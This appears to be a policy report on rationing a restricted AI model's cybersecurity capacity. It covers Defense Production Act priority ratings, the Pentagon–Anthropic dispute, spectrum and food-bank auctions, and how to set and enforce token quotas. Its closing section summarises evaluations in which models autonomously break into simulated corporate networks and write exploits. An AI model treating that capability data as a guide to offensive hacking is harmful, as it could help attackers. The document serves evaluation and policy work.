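This protection was at issue when Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War, when military work was taking up parts and labour. A jury awarded the airline more than $24 million. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976 and held that the protection could cover officials' informal requests for priority as well as formal ratings.

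On that reasoning, a software firm that lost its Mythos tokens to the NSA and then suffered a break-in would have a weak claim against Anthropic. The claim would be stronger if Anthropic had cut 60 units to fill an order for 30 and sold the other 30 elsewhere, because the extra cut didn't result from complying with the order. A developer that receives a rated order should record which customers it displaced, by how much and why.

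### When priorities aren't enough

Priorities settle which order comes first. Allocations let the government decide how a firm uses its capacity before anyone has placed an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) laid down the procedures, as a 2009 law required. They provide for three kinds of allocation order:

- A *set-aside* makes a firm reserve capacity for rated orders that it expects to receive. The provider in the example might have to keep 30 units a day free.
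- A *directive* makes a firm take certain actions or refrain from them. Commerce could tell the provider to move 20 units from video generation to security work.
- An *allotment* sets the maximum quantity that a particular use may consume, such as 40 units a day for consumer chatbots.

A set-aside wastes capacity when the expected orders don't arrive, unless officials run it as a soft reserve and let others borrow the units at short notice.

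The Act restricts the use of either power to control the general civilian market. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), officials must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary of Commerce sends findings for industrial goods through two White House advisers for the President's approval. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit such control to one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days.

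This safeguard may not cover AI, because the Act applies it to "any material" and the regulations define services separately from materials. They define materials as goods, products and technical information, along with services ancillary to their use. If a court treated inference as a service in its own right, a President might be able to ration it across the civilian market without making either finding. The one-year limit in the June amendment would have the same gap.

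### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, but sometimes late, so the law lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 a defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of part of a stopgap funding bill, moves Title I's expiry date to 11 December 2026. The President signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Title I therefore appears to be in force in early December, but it will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again. The Interior Department, which had recently gained its own power to rate energy orders, was still issuing rules under Title I that week.

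The protection against claims is one of a few provisions that don't expire, so a supplier that had already complied would still be protected after a lapse. Some military ratings might also survive, because DPAS draws part of its authority from a separate law, the Selective Service Act of 1948. That law is less likely to help CISA or a hospital. If a developer relied on ratings to order its queue, the Pentagon could still have priority in mid-December when civilian agencies no longer did.

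### Does inference count as a covered service?

The regulations define services as any effort needed for, or incidental to, the production, delivery or use of an industrial resource, or for national defence programmes generally. Running a model to look for flaws in a weapons system easily fits that definition. The developer's data centre also counts as a facility, which the regulations define to include buildings and services relating to their use.

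The government also has a precedent in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, which used the Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Rozenshtein observes that this makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. However, Biden relied on the information powers in Title VII, which require companies to provide information but don't take anything from their customers.

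DPAS excludes communications services covered by a 2012 executive order on emergency communications. A provider could argue that this exclusion covers an online AI service because it reaches users over a network, but the scarce part is computation in a data centre, and the same reasoning would exclude every online service. A rated order for ordinary access to a model that the developer already sells would probably stand.

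### The Pentagon's threat of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the model, so giving its orders priority would not have settled it.

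Rozenshtein considers two demands that Hegseth might have had in mind, one of which was for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this would be the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. The regulations partly support Anthropic, since a supplier may normally refuse a buyer that won't meet its usual terms. But Commerce can override that refusal, and the allocations power lets the President set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power favours the government, but he quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

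The more extreme demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, has argued that if Congress had wanted to make firms supply products they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Agencies including FEMA have read the Act more broadly. The government could also point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording, and forcing a company to retrain a model might violate its freedom of speech.

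The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorises compulsion, than the FBI did under a general law about court orders.

The threat could work without a court ruling. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency halt. The uncertainty also puts pressure on the company. But Anthropic didn't give way, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein points out that this label is hard to reconcile with a claim that the country's defence depends on the company's technology.

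The distinction between queue priority and changes to the product also bears on the April dispute over Mythos, in which White House officials feared that 70 more partners would slow the government's use of the model. A DO order for a fixed daily amount would have protected the NSA's supply of tokens however many partners Anthropic added, and the new companies could have shared the rest. It would not have addressed the officials' other fear, that adding partners would make misuse more likely. But it would have separated the two concerns and left Anthropic free to add partners if the concern about misuse proved the weaker one.

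### What ratings have achieved

The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes ratings as standard in nearly all eligible Pentagon contracts. Most ratings cause no visible dispute, so people remember the unusual cases.

In 2007 the Pentagon gave its top priority rating to MRAPs, armoured vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The rating put manufacturers first in line for scarce supplies such as armour steel, and production rose from a handful a month early in the year to more than a thousand a month by December. But the Pentagon also spread the work among several manufacturers and paid to expand suppliers' plants, so the rating explains only part of the increase.

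During the COVID-19 pandemic, the health department used the Act in a $489 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The company had never made one, but it finished the order with a specialist partner by the end of August 2020. General Motors had begun work before the government ordered it to, so the case is weak evidence on whether officials can force an unwilling firm to make something new. By the time the last machines arrived, the worst of the feared shortage had passed.

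Ratings for vaccines show the harm to others more clearly. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a disease that can damage eyesight. The contractor that filled its vials had to give the production slots to COVID-19 vaccines, and patients waited until the following spring. The vaccines got the slots because of their rating, without anyone comparing the two. Few people would have put the eye drug first, but a more urgent drug would have been displaced in the same way.

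A priority rating can also stay in force after it is no longer needed. In 2021 vaccine makers abroad complained that US orders were holding up filters and other supplies. That June the White House removed the ratings from three vaccines that US regulators had not authorised, which let suppliers decide whose orders to fill first. A rating on a restricted model would also need an end date, especially since Anthropic's capacity can change within a month.

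### Ranking by purpose instead of benefit

DPAS gives a rated order priority because of the programme it serves, regardless of what the displaced customers would have done with the capacity. In the earlier comparison of marginal benefits, a software firm's second billion tokens would repair 20 serious flaws. If an agency with a DO rating used those tokens to repair two flaws in an office payroll system, there would be 18 fewer repairs, but the agency's order would still take precedence.

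Defenders of the system can reply that benefit is hard to measure, and that a government has to act before it has the measurements. It may also know about an attack that it can't describe to the developer. These are good arguments for limited priority in an emergency, but they are weaker for routine scans, where the agency and the developer could compare results after a month.

Another worry is that too many orders will get the top rating. Early in the Second World War, US officials gave military orders graded ratings. So many orders received the highest grade that officials created higher ones, and a top rating no longer guaranteed steel. In late 1942 they announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which instead gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its own programmes. Officials used the same approach in the Korean War.

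Today's system guards against this drift by having only two levels. Within the Pentagon, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can approve a DX rating. But this pushes the problem down to the DO level, where a fighter jet's software and a clerk's chatbot can have equal priority. When equally rated orders conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date. If the dates are the same, it fills the one it received first. Agencies would want tokens every day, so nearly all of their orders would have the same dates. The NSA, which had Mythos about two months before CISA, could then stay ahead of CISA just because it ordered earlier.

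The definition of national defence can also widen over time. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition" to subsidise favoured industries. That criticism is mainly about Title III money, but officials have also used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula, and one current bill would add housing to the definition. A wider definition helps some deserving claimants, such as hospitals, but makes a rating less useful for deciding which of them should go first.

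### Capacity for attack

The government could also use rated orders for offensive hacking. Military programmes fall within the definition of national defence, so the NSA could take tokens from companies that repair software and use them to find flaws for its own operations. This would delay repairs and could leave the displaced companies running software with a flaw that their government knows about and hasn't reported.

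The US government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a review board. The board includes intelligence and military bodies and the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and State. The NSA runs its secretariat. Members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. They can tell the vendor, or keep the flaw secret and reconsider the decision each year.

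The charter favours disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, which answers part of the objection. But agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the board may disclose. The board also handles far fewer flaws than a model like Mythos can find. According to an unclassified report, 39 flaws were disclosed through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months. An agency that used a large share of Mythos could find enough flaws to occupy the board for years.

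If a restricted model found the flaw, attackers with a similar model will probably find it too, perhaps within eight months, which is how far downloadable models have trailed the best ones. A secret flaw therefore loses its value faster and exposes the public sooner, which strengthens the case for telling the vendor. It would be reasonable to require an agency that takes tokens from defenders to submit its findings to the board within days and give the board the staff to review them.

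### The example of emergency telephone calls

The government already gets priority on private telephone networks without owning them or dictating their products. CISA runs two services for times when these networks are congested, such as after a disaster, when many people call at once. Approved users of the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service dial an access number and a personal code, while users of the Wireless Priority Service dial *272 before a number on a mobile phone. The carrier then moves the call ahead of others waiting for a free line.

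The mobile service has five priority levels, based on the user's job. Senior government leaders come first, followed by military and disaster commanders, public health and law enforcement commanders, utilities and welfare services, and finally people who manage recovery. A power company can therefore qualify without waiting for an agency to rate an order. Originally, a priority call waited for the next free line and did not interrupt other calls. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission allowed carriers to interrupt ordinary calls, but not 911 calls, for users in the top two levels.

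Much of this would suit a restricted model. Waiting for the next free slot works even better for inference than for calls, because even an agent's all-night scan consists of many short requests. The developer could let a CISA request go next without stopping anyone's work halfway. Officials could also approve users and their priority levels before an emergency, instead of arguing about definitions during one.

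Priority on an AI model can let one user take far more capacity than telephone priority does. An official with a priority code can make only one call at a time, so a few hundred thousand approved users barely affect a national network. An agency with priority on Mythos could start 10,000 agents at once and fill every machine. Its priority would need to come with a cap on tokens, which neither a DO rating nor a telephone code includes.

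## Selling or reserving capacity: methods from radio spectrum

The carriers that give officials priority on mobile networks depend on radio frequencies, which are also scarce. Transmitters using the same frequency in the same area interfere with one another, so somebody has to decide who may use it. Since the 1920s the US government has tried choosing the most deserving applicant, drawing lots, and selling to the highest bidder. An AI developer could divide its tokens in any of these ways and would face some of the same problems.

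### From hearings to auctions

In the early 1920s the Secretary of Commerce gave a radio licence to anyone who applied, and set only the frequency, place and hours. In 1926 a court ruled that the Secretary could not impose even those limits, and stations began to interfere with each other's signals. The next year Congress made "public interest, convenience, or necessity" the test for a licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934. When several applicants wanted the same licence, it held a *comparative hearing*, at which each argued that it would serve the public best.

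Bazelon, Beider and Moore report in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, that hearings for spectrum licences often took months or years. Once several applicants had met the technical and financial standards, commissioners had little basis for choosing between them, and critics accused them of relying on trivial differences or political favour.

In 1982 Congress let the FCC use lotteries instead, reasoning that any qualified applicant would be acceptable. Entering was cheap and winners could resell their licences, so many speculators applied. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular telephone licences, and sorting them took much of the time the lotteries were meant to save. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars by chance.

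Decades earlier, the economist Ronald Coase had proposed another method in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He argued that frequencies are a business input like any other, and that the government could auction or give away the rights to them, provided the holders could trade. Officials prevented interference by restricting what each station could do. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, draw a parallel with landowners, who also get in one another's way but settle most conflicts by trading and negotiating. The government's main job would be to define what each right covered. If trading was cheap, the frequency would end up with whoever valued it most, no matter who held it first.

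Communications experts mocked the idea of auctioning spectrum, and broadcasters opposed it. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, partly to reduce the budget deficit. The first, in July 1994, offered ten nationwide paging licences. Bids totalled more than $100 million in the first round and $617 million by the end. Under a lottery, that money would have gone to the licence winners.

According to Gregson, in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, bidders had promised $23 billion by October 1997, and the Treasury had collected about $12 billion. The FCC (1999) told Congress that awarding licences had taken 720 days on average by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The agency was defending its own programme, and its figures count only the time after companies applied. Including the time needed to write the rules, the whole process normally took 18 months to two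 years.

### How a simultaneous auction works

The FCC had to sell hundreds of licences whose values depended on one another. Suppose a phone company would pay $30 million for a licence in either of two neighbouring cities, but $100 million for both, because its customers travel between them. If the FCC sells the licences one after the other, the company has to bid on the first without knowing what the second will cost. It might pay $60 million for the first, lose the second to a rival, and be left with a licence worth only $30 million to it.

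The FCC's answer was the *simultaneous multiple-round auction*, which nobody had tested on this scale. According to the FCC's guidance and its 1999 report, it runs like this:

1. The FCC publishes the licences and the rules. Each company files a short application that discloses its owners and names the licences it may want.
2. Each company pays a deposit, which buys bidding units. Licences for large cities use more units than those for small towns, and a company can't bid in any round on more than its units cover.
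3. All the licences go on sale together, in timed rounds. After each round the FCC shows bidders every bid but hides who placed it, to make collusion harder.
4. The highest bid on each licence stands until somebody beats it. As prices rise, a company can bid again, switch to another licence or drop out.
5. Each company must bid on a set share of its units in every round or lose some of them. This *activity rule* stops companies from hiding their interest until the end.
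6. Bidding closes on every licence at once, when a round brings no new bids. Winners have ten business days to complete their down payments and file a full application, which rivals can challenge.

The phone company can now watch both prices rise and stop bidding when the total nears $100 million. But a rival might still outbid it on one city late in the sale and leave it with only the other.

The FCC still auctions spectrum licences. An auction in June 2026 ran for 72 rounds over three weeks, and seven of the 17 qualified bidders won 200 licences for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction 113* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that auctions had little or no harmful effect on consumer prices, network building or competition, but that the evidence on small businesses was less clear.

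### Caps, discounts and reserved frequencies

Congress didn't want the highest bid to be the only test for awarding licences, so the FCC corrected auction results in three ways, one of which was to cap how much spectrum a company could hold. Established mobile companies could buy only limited amounts in their home markets, even where they would have paid the most, because part of a licence's value to them was keeping a competitor out. Through most of the 1990s, no company could hold more than 45 megahertz of mobile frequencies in most areas.

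The FCC also helped small firms to bid. It reserved an auction that ended in 1996 for small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities, and offered discounts called bidding credits. Winners had ten years to pay at low interest, with no principal due for the first six. Bidders used the easy terms to outbid each other. They paid $1.35 per person per megahertz, compared with $0.51 in an earlier auction open to large companies.

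The biggest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences, paid roughly a tenth of that, and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and sold them again in 2001 for nearly $16 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from cancelling a licence because its holder hadn't paid. The frequencies went largely unused while the courts decided. Gregson reports that the FCC had seen this danger by 1997, when it asked Congress to declare that licences were not property.

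The FCC dropped the instalment plan but kept the discounts, and large companies found a way to use them. In an auction that closed in January 2015, two little-known firms won 702 licences and claimed a 25% discount for very small businesses, worth about $3.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) reports that the satellite television company DISH had supplied about 98% of the money. The FCC refused the discount, and the firms gave up 197 of the licences. Winslow's *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction* (2026) reports that these stayed unused until the June 2026 auction, which raised enough that DISH did not have to cover a shortfall.

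The rules are now stricter. In deciding who qualifies for a discount, the FCC (2025) counts the revenues of an applicant's affiliates and controlling owners, as well as those of certain investors who will use more than a quarter of a licence's capacity. Firms that take a discount may have to pay it back if they soon sell the licence to a company that wouldn't have qualified. These rules stopped the abuse, but discounts in the June auction came to only $541,250, about 0.015% of the total, so they did almost nothing for small firms.

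The FCC and the Commerce Department assign frequencies directly to the police, fire services and federal agencies instead of auctioning them (Congressional Research Service, 2004). A fire service can't charge people for the fires it keeps from reaching them, so its bid would depend on its town's tax revenue. In 2012 Congress reserved 20 megahertz for a national emergency network, which is in effect a soft reserve. AT&T runs the network and can sell its spare capacity to ordinary customers, who must give way to emergency crews.

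### Sharing idle frequencies at 3.5 GHz

A more elaborate version operates in a band around 3.5 gigahertz that the Navy uses for radar. The radars are mostly near the coast and don't run all the time, so keeping everyone else out everywhere wasted most of the band. The FCC let other users in at two lower levels of priority.

| Tier | Users | How they get in | Who can displace them |
|---|---|---|---|
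| Incumbent access | Navy radar, some satellite stations | They were there first | Nobody |
| Priority access | Holders of county licences | They buy a licence at auction | Incumbents |
| General access | Anyone with approved equipment | They register at no charge | Both higher tiers |

Automated databases tell each transmitter which channel it may use. When coastal sensors detect radar, the databases move nearby users to another channel or switch them off within minutes. Companies paid about $4.6 billion for priority licences, the middle tier of access, under the terms in the FCC's *Auction of Priority Access Licenses for the 3550–3650 MHz Band* (2020). General users may transmit on a licensed channel until the buyer's network starts operating, so a company can't keep a channel empty just by buying a licence. Priority licences can cover only 70 of the band's 150 megahertz, so general users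 always have some room.

A developer could arrange a restricted model's capacity similarly. Government emergency orders would come first, then approved partners with reserved amounts, then any approved user whose work can wait. Because the lowest tier has no guaranteed capacity, it suits jobs that lose little if they pause for an hour, such as overnight scans of open-source code, but not a hospital with an intruder in its network.

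### When price is a poor guide

A phone company's bid for a spectrum licence is a fair measure of the licence's value because it depends on what customers will pay for calls. A bid for computing capacity to do security work can mislead because some claimants have more money than others, and because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't bidding.

Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), worked out how much differences in wealth matter. The paper compares two ways of dividing a fixed supply: selling it at the price that just clears the market, or giving everyone the same amount. Each buyer's demand is

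*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *p* is the price, *ε* is how much more the buyer needs than the average, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to that buyer, which is higher for the poor. *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. Weitzman defines the ideal share as the average supply plus *ε*, which is what each person would buy if all had the same income.

Weitzman then judges each method by its average squared distance from the ideal. Equal rations don't adjust for differences in need, so their error is the variance of *ε*. Selling lets people with greater need buy more, but it also lets the rich buy more, so its error is *B*²*p*² times the variance of *λ*. Selling works better when the first error is larger, as when needs vary widely and wealth varies little. A higher market price favors rationing because it increases the effect of wealth on who buys more.

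In this example, four claimants share 40 units:

| Claimant | Ideal share | Equal rations | Sold at the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Average squared error | | 4 | 9 |

Equal rations produce a smaller error than selling here. If the ideal shares were 15 and 5 instead of 12 and 8, the error from equal rations would rise to 25, while the error from selling would stay at 9.

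The result assumes that need and wealth are unrelated, that demand is linear, as in the formula, and that whoever divides the supply cannot tell the claimants apart. Weitzman also leaves out what happens to the money, while warning that this may matter most.

Claimants for a restricted model differ widely in how much capacity they need and how easily they can pay for it. A power company might have work for half a billion tokens a day when an intelligence agency has work for 6 billion, and that difference favours selling. But at the current list price for Mythos 5.2, half a billion tokens a day, with 25 read for each one written, would cost about $1.7 million a year. A large bank could easily afford that, while a small utility might have to lay off engineers to pay it.

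Unlike Weitzman's imaginary planner, the developer has vetted the claimants and knows roughly what they are, so it can group those with similar budgets. Selling capacity would then do less harm among banks and software makers, where wealth matters less to the outcome, while utilities and hospitals could draw on a separate reserve.

Even if all bidders were equally wealthy, their bids wouldn't reliably reflect the total benefit of a scan. Suppose a scan would cut the chance of a serious attack on a water utility by one percentage point. The attack would cost the utility $5 million in repairs and the town $200 million in illness and closed businesses, so the scan is worth $50,000 to the utility and $2.05 million to everyone together. A software firm that bids $300,000 for the same tokens will win them, even if its scan would prevent only $400,000 of harm in total.

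Economists call the town's losses an *externality*, an effect on third parties that the price leaves out. A public subsidy of $2 million would correct the utility's bid, but someone would first have to estimate the harm and its likelihood, which is the same work as ranking claimants by consequence. Software makers' bids also leave out harm, because their customers bear most of it when a flaw gets through. And an agency that wants to find flaws and keep them secret could bid very highly for tokens and use them in ways that leave the public less safe.

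### Bidding without money

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food, found a way to learn what claimants want without favoring the wealthier ones. It handles about 300 million pounds of food a year for some 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it ranked them by how much food they had received relative to the number of poor people they served, and offered each truckload to the one at the top. The food bank had four to six hours to reply, and a load it refused still counted as received.

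Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received and didn't know what else they had. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) recounts how the director of an Idaho food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes complained when the charity offered more.

Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the replacement, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Each food bank gets a budget of an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. It can enter sealed bids for truckloads twice a day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight the charity returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need. Shares buy nothing else, so a food bank that raises a lot of money has no advantage in the bidding.

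Several rules protect the smaller food banks. They can borrow shares, and two or more can bid together for one truckload. Because bids are sealed, a large food bank can't gain by paying somebody to watch the auction and outbid everyone in the last minute. Food banks can also bid negative amounts, in which case the charity pays them shares to take food nobody wants.

The bids revealed preferences the charity hadn't known about. A pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks with good local donors saved their shares for scarce items or left them unspent, and prices fell for the other food banks. Those with poor local supplies received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than under the old system. One director on the design committee, who had objected, "I am a socialist. That's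 why I run a food bank," became one of the system's strongest supporters. The auction still runs twice a day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

A developer could give each approved claimant a daily budget of points, based on reach and consequence, and take bids for blocks of tokens. The points spent each day would go back to the claimants at midnight in proportion to their budgets, so a utility with 20% of the total budget would get back 200 points if claimants spent 1,000. Because points can't buy anything else, the utility would not have to choose between a scan and a new pump. Its budget could also reflect the harm to the town, which its cash bid leaves out. A claimant with no engineers free to check findings would tend to save its points, so the developer would learn something about absorptive capacity without asking.

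Prendergast gives two reasons why the system suited food banks. Food arrives every day, so a food bank that loses today can bid again tomorrow. The same food banks also take part for years, so saving makes sense. Both reasons apply to approved users of an AI model. But tokens vary less than groceries, so the developer would learn less from bids unless it sold distinct products, such as peak hours, nights or faster replies.

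Emergencies would be harder to handle. If researchers announced a flaw in widely used software, all the claimants would bid at once, and a hospital that had spent its points the day before would lose to one that had saved them. Feeding America set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, and no food bank ever used it. A developer couldn't count on appeals being so rare, so it would need to reserve some capacity, outside the bidding, for responding to attacks in progress.

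### List prices, fast mode and donated credits

Anthropic uses none of these methods for Mythos 5.2. It sells the model to every approved customer at the same list price and decides separately whom to approve. Companies in other industries also often keep their list prices and ration during a shortage. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, explains in a paper written with oil shortages in mind that firms may find this cheaper than searching for the market price. They may also gain loyalty by looking after regular customers. A list price means a utility doesn't have to outbid a bank, but the regular customers a seller favors may not be the ones with the most to lose.

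Anthropic sells a fast mode for Mythos 5.2 at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, double the standard rate. Paying more for quick replies makes sense for a company fighting off an intruder. But a rich company can also buy speed for routine work, and the extra speed may use up capacity that others need.

A developer can speed up replies by putting fewer users in each batch. By Epoch AI's unadjusted formulas, halving a batch from 870 users to 435 makes replies about 17% faster but cuts total output by 40%. If fast mode works similarly, offering it during a shortage makes the shortage worse. A developer could then limit it to claimants who report an attack, much as emergency telephone priority goes only to approved officials.

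Donated credits help a claimant pay, as FCC bidding credits did, but when the list price is fixed, they lengthen the queue instead of raising the price. They also buy more tokens when prices fall, so a partner that saved its credits from April could now buy about three times as many. A developer that wants to promise a definite amount of help should give credits in tokens, with an expiry date, and reserve the machine time to serve them.

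The developer should also check who benefits. A large security vendor could sign up dozens of small utilities and use their free tokens for its own products, much as DISH used two small firms. The FCC's approach would work here. The developer could count tokens against whoever directs the work and sees the results, even if the account is in another name.

### Trading quotas without reselling access

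Fixed quotas waste tokens when some claimants can't use their allotment, and trading would move those tokens to others. Food banks already trade surplus food this way, auctioning about 12 million pounds of it a year. They bid in shares, the auction's currency, and the seller keeps the winning bid.

Selling tokens for cash works less well than selling them for points. Weitzman accepts that trading ration tickets leaves both buyer and seller better off in their own eyes. But those who need the goods most may not end up with more of them. A utility short of money might sell its tokens to a bank and spend the proceeds on pipes, leaving the town as exposed as before. Points would avoid this, because the utility could use them only to get tokens later.

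Resale also conflicts with vetting. The FCC can let companies trade licences because a new owner doesn't gain the ability to attack anybody. A resold Mythos login could give a criminal a model that writes exploits, and British officials already blame illegal resellers of ordinary AI access for part of this autumn's rise in attacks. But *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996), which extends Weitzman's model, finds that preventing resale makes rationing less efficient, because the government must pay to run the distribution. The developer of a restricted model pays most of that cost anyway, because it has to know who is using the model.

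The developer can let claimants trade quotas without changing anyone's access. A claimant would return its spare tokens to the developer, which would add them to the account of another approved claimant. The recipient could use them only for the work its own tier allows. Claimants would not share passwords, and the developer would still see every request.

### Capacity that grows and expires

Bazelon and colleagues call radio spectrum "a limited but instantly renewable resource". A frequency can be reused in full as soon as a transmitter stops using it, and although better equipment can carry more data on it, the amount of spectrum stays the same. The FCC can therefore sell rights that last for a decade or more. Licences in the 2015 auction ran for 12 years and were renewable for another ten.

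Unused server time is also wasted, so the 3.5 gigahertz rule, which lets lower tiers use whatever higher tiers leave idle, carries over well. Long licences are a poorer fit because computing capacity keeps growing. Suppose a developer with capacity for 10 billion tokens a day sells a utility 2 billion of them. If capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI expected for the world's supply, the utility's share drops from 20% to about 6%. If the developer had instead sold it 20% of capacity, the utility would have 6.8 billion tokens a day, perhaps far more than its engineers could handle.

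Sales also have to be quick. Capacity growing at that rate would more than double in the 233 days that the FCC's early auctions took on average, so the shortage might end before anyone won. A simpler design, the *clock auction*, would suit tokens better because one block of tokens is much like another. The seller announces a price for each type of unit, bidders say how many they want, and the price rises until total demand no longer exceeds supply. The FCC's *Forward Auction Clock Phase* (2015) says this format finishes in a fraction of the time, so a developer could run one every week.

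A developer faces less risk of a case like NextWave's because it runs the machines itself and can stop serving a customer who doesn't pay. It could still write into each contract that unused tokens return to the pool if the customer defaults, so that no bankruptcy court has to decide who owns them.

The developer's own incentives are a bigger problem. Bazelon and colleagues warned that officials might hold back spectrum to keep auction prices high. The FCC's auction proceeds go to the Treasury, but a developer would keep the money, and it also decides how many of its machines go to research. Auctioning restricted access would therefore reward the developer for limiting supply. The developer could reduce this incentive by announcing before each sale how much capacity it will offer, and by spending the proceeds on more servers for the same users.

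## Setting each claimant's share and enforcing it on the servers

In an auction, claimants' bids determine their shares. A developer that sets the shares itself has to estimate what each claimant would do with more tokens, then enforce those shares on its servers. Researchers have found that the returns to extra tokens differ widely across several kinds of security work.

### What extra tokens buy

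The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular to give models far larger token budgets for hacking exercises than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens spent per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of the tasks.

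AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect in hours of human work. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they managed tasks that take about 14 hours. The number of tokens a task needs grows almost in proportion to the time it takes a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

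Some jobs produce nothing until the allowance is large enough. In a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts in April and was still improving at the limit of 100 million. A newer version finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The network has no defenders, so these results are better evidence of how returns grow than of the chance of breaking into a real company.

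Weaker models stall much sooner. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The US standards agency NIST reports averages of 11 steps for GLM-5.2, 17 for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and 28.5 for the most capable US models, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. A claimant whose model has stalled needs a better model, because more tokens for the old one would achieve little.

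Returns also flatten early in some defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on hacking puzzles and questions about recorded break-ins, with a spending cap on each. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, raising the cap on the puzzles from $0.80 to $2.10 raised the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the break-ins, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The strongest models came close to their best scores after about 20 searches and other actions. The questions are public and models could answer some of them from memory, which may exaggerate the flattening. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. An investigator reading old logs often can't check their work this way.

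These results suggest that allowances should depend on the type of work. A hospital investigating a break-in to its network needs a modest number of tokens right away, while a software maker searching a large program for security flaws needs far more but can wait until the evening.

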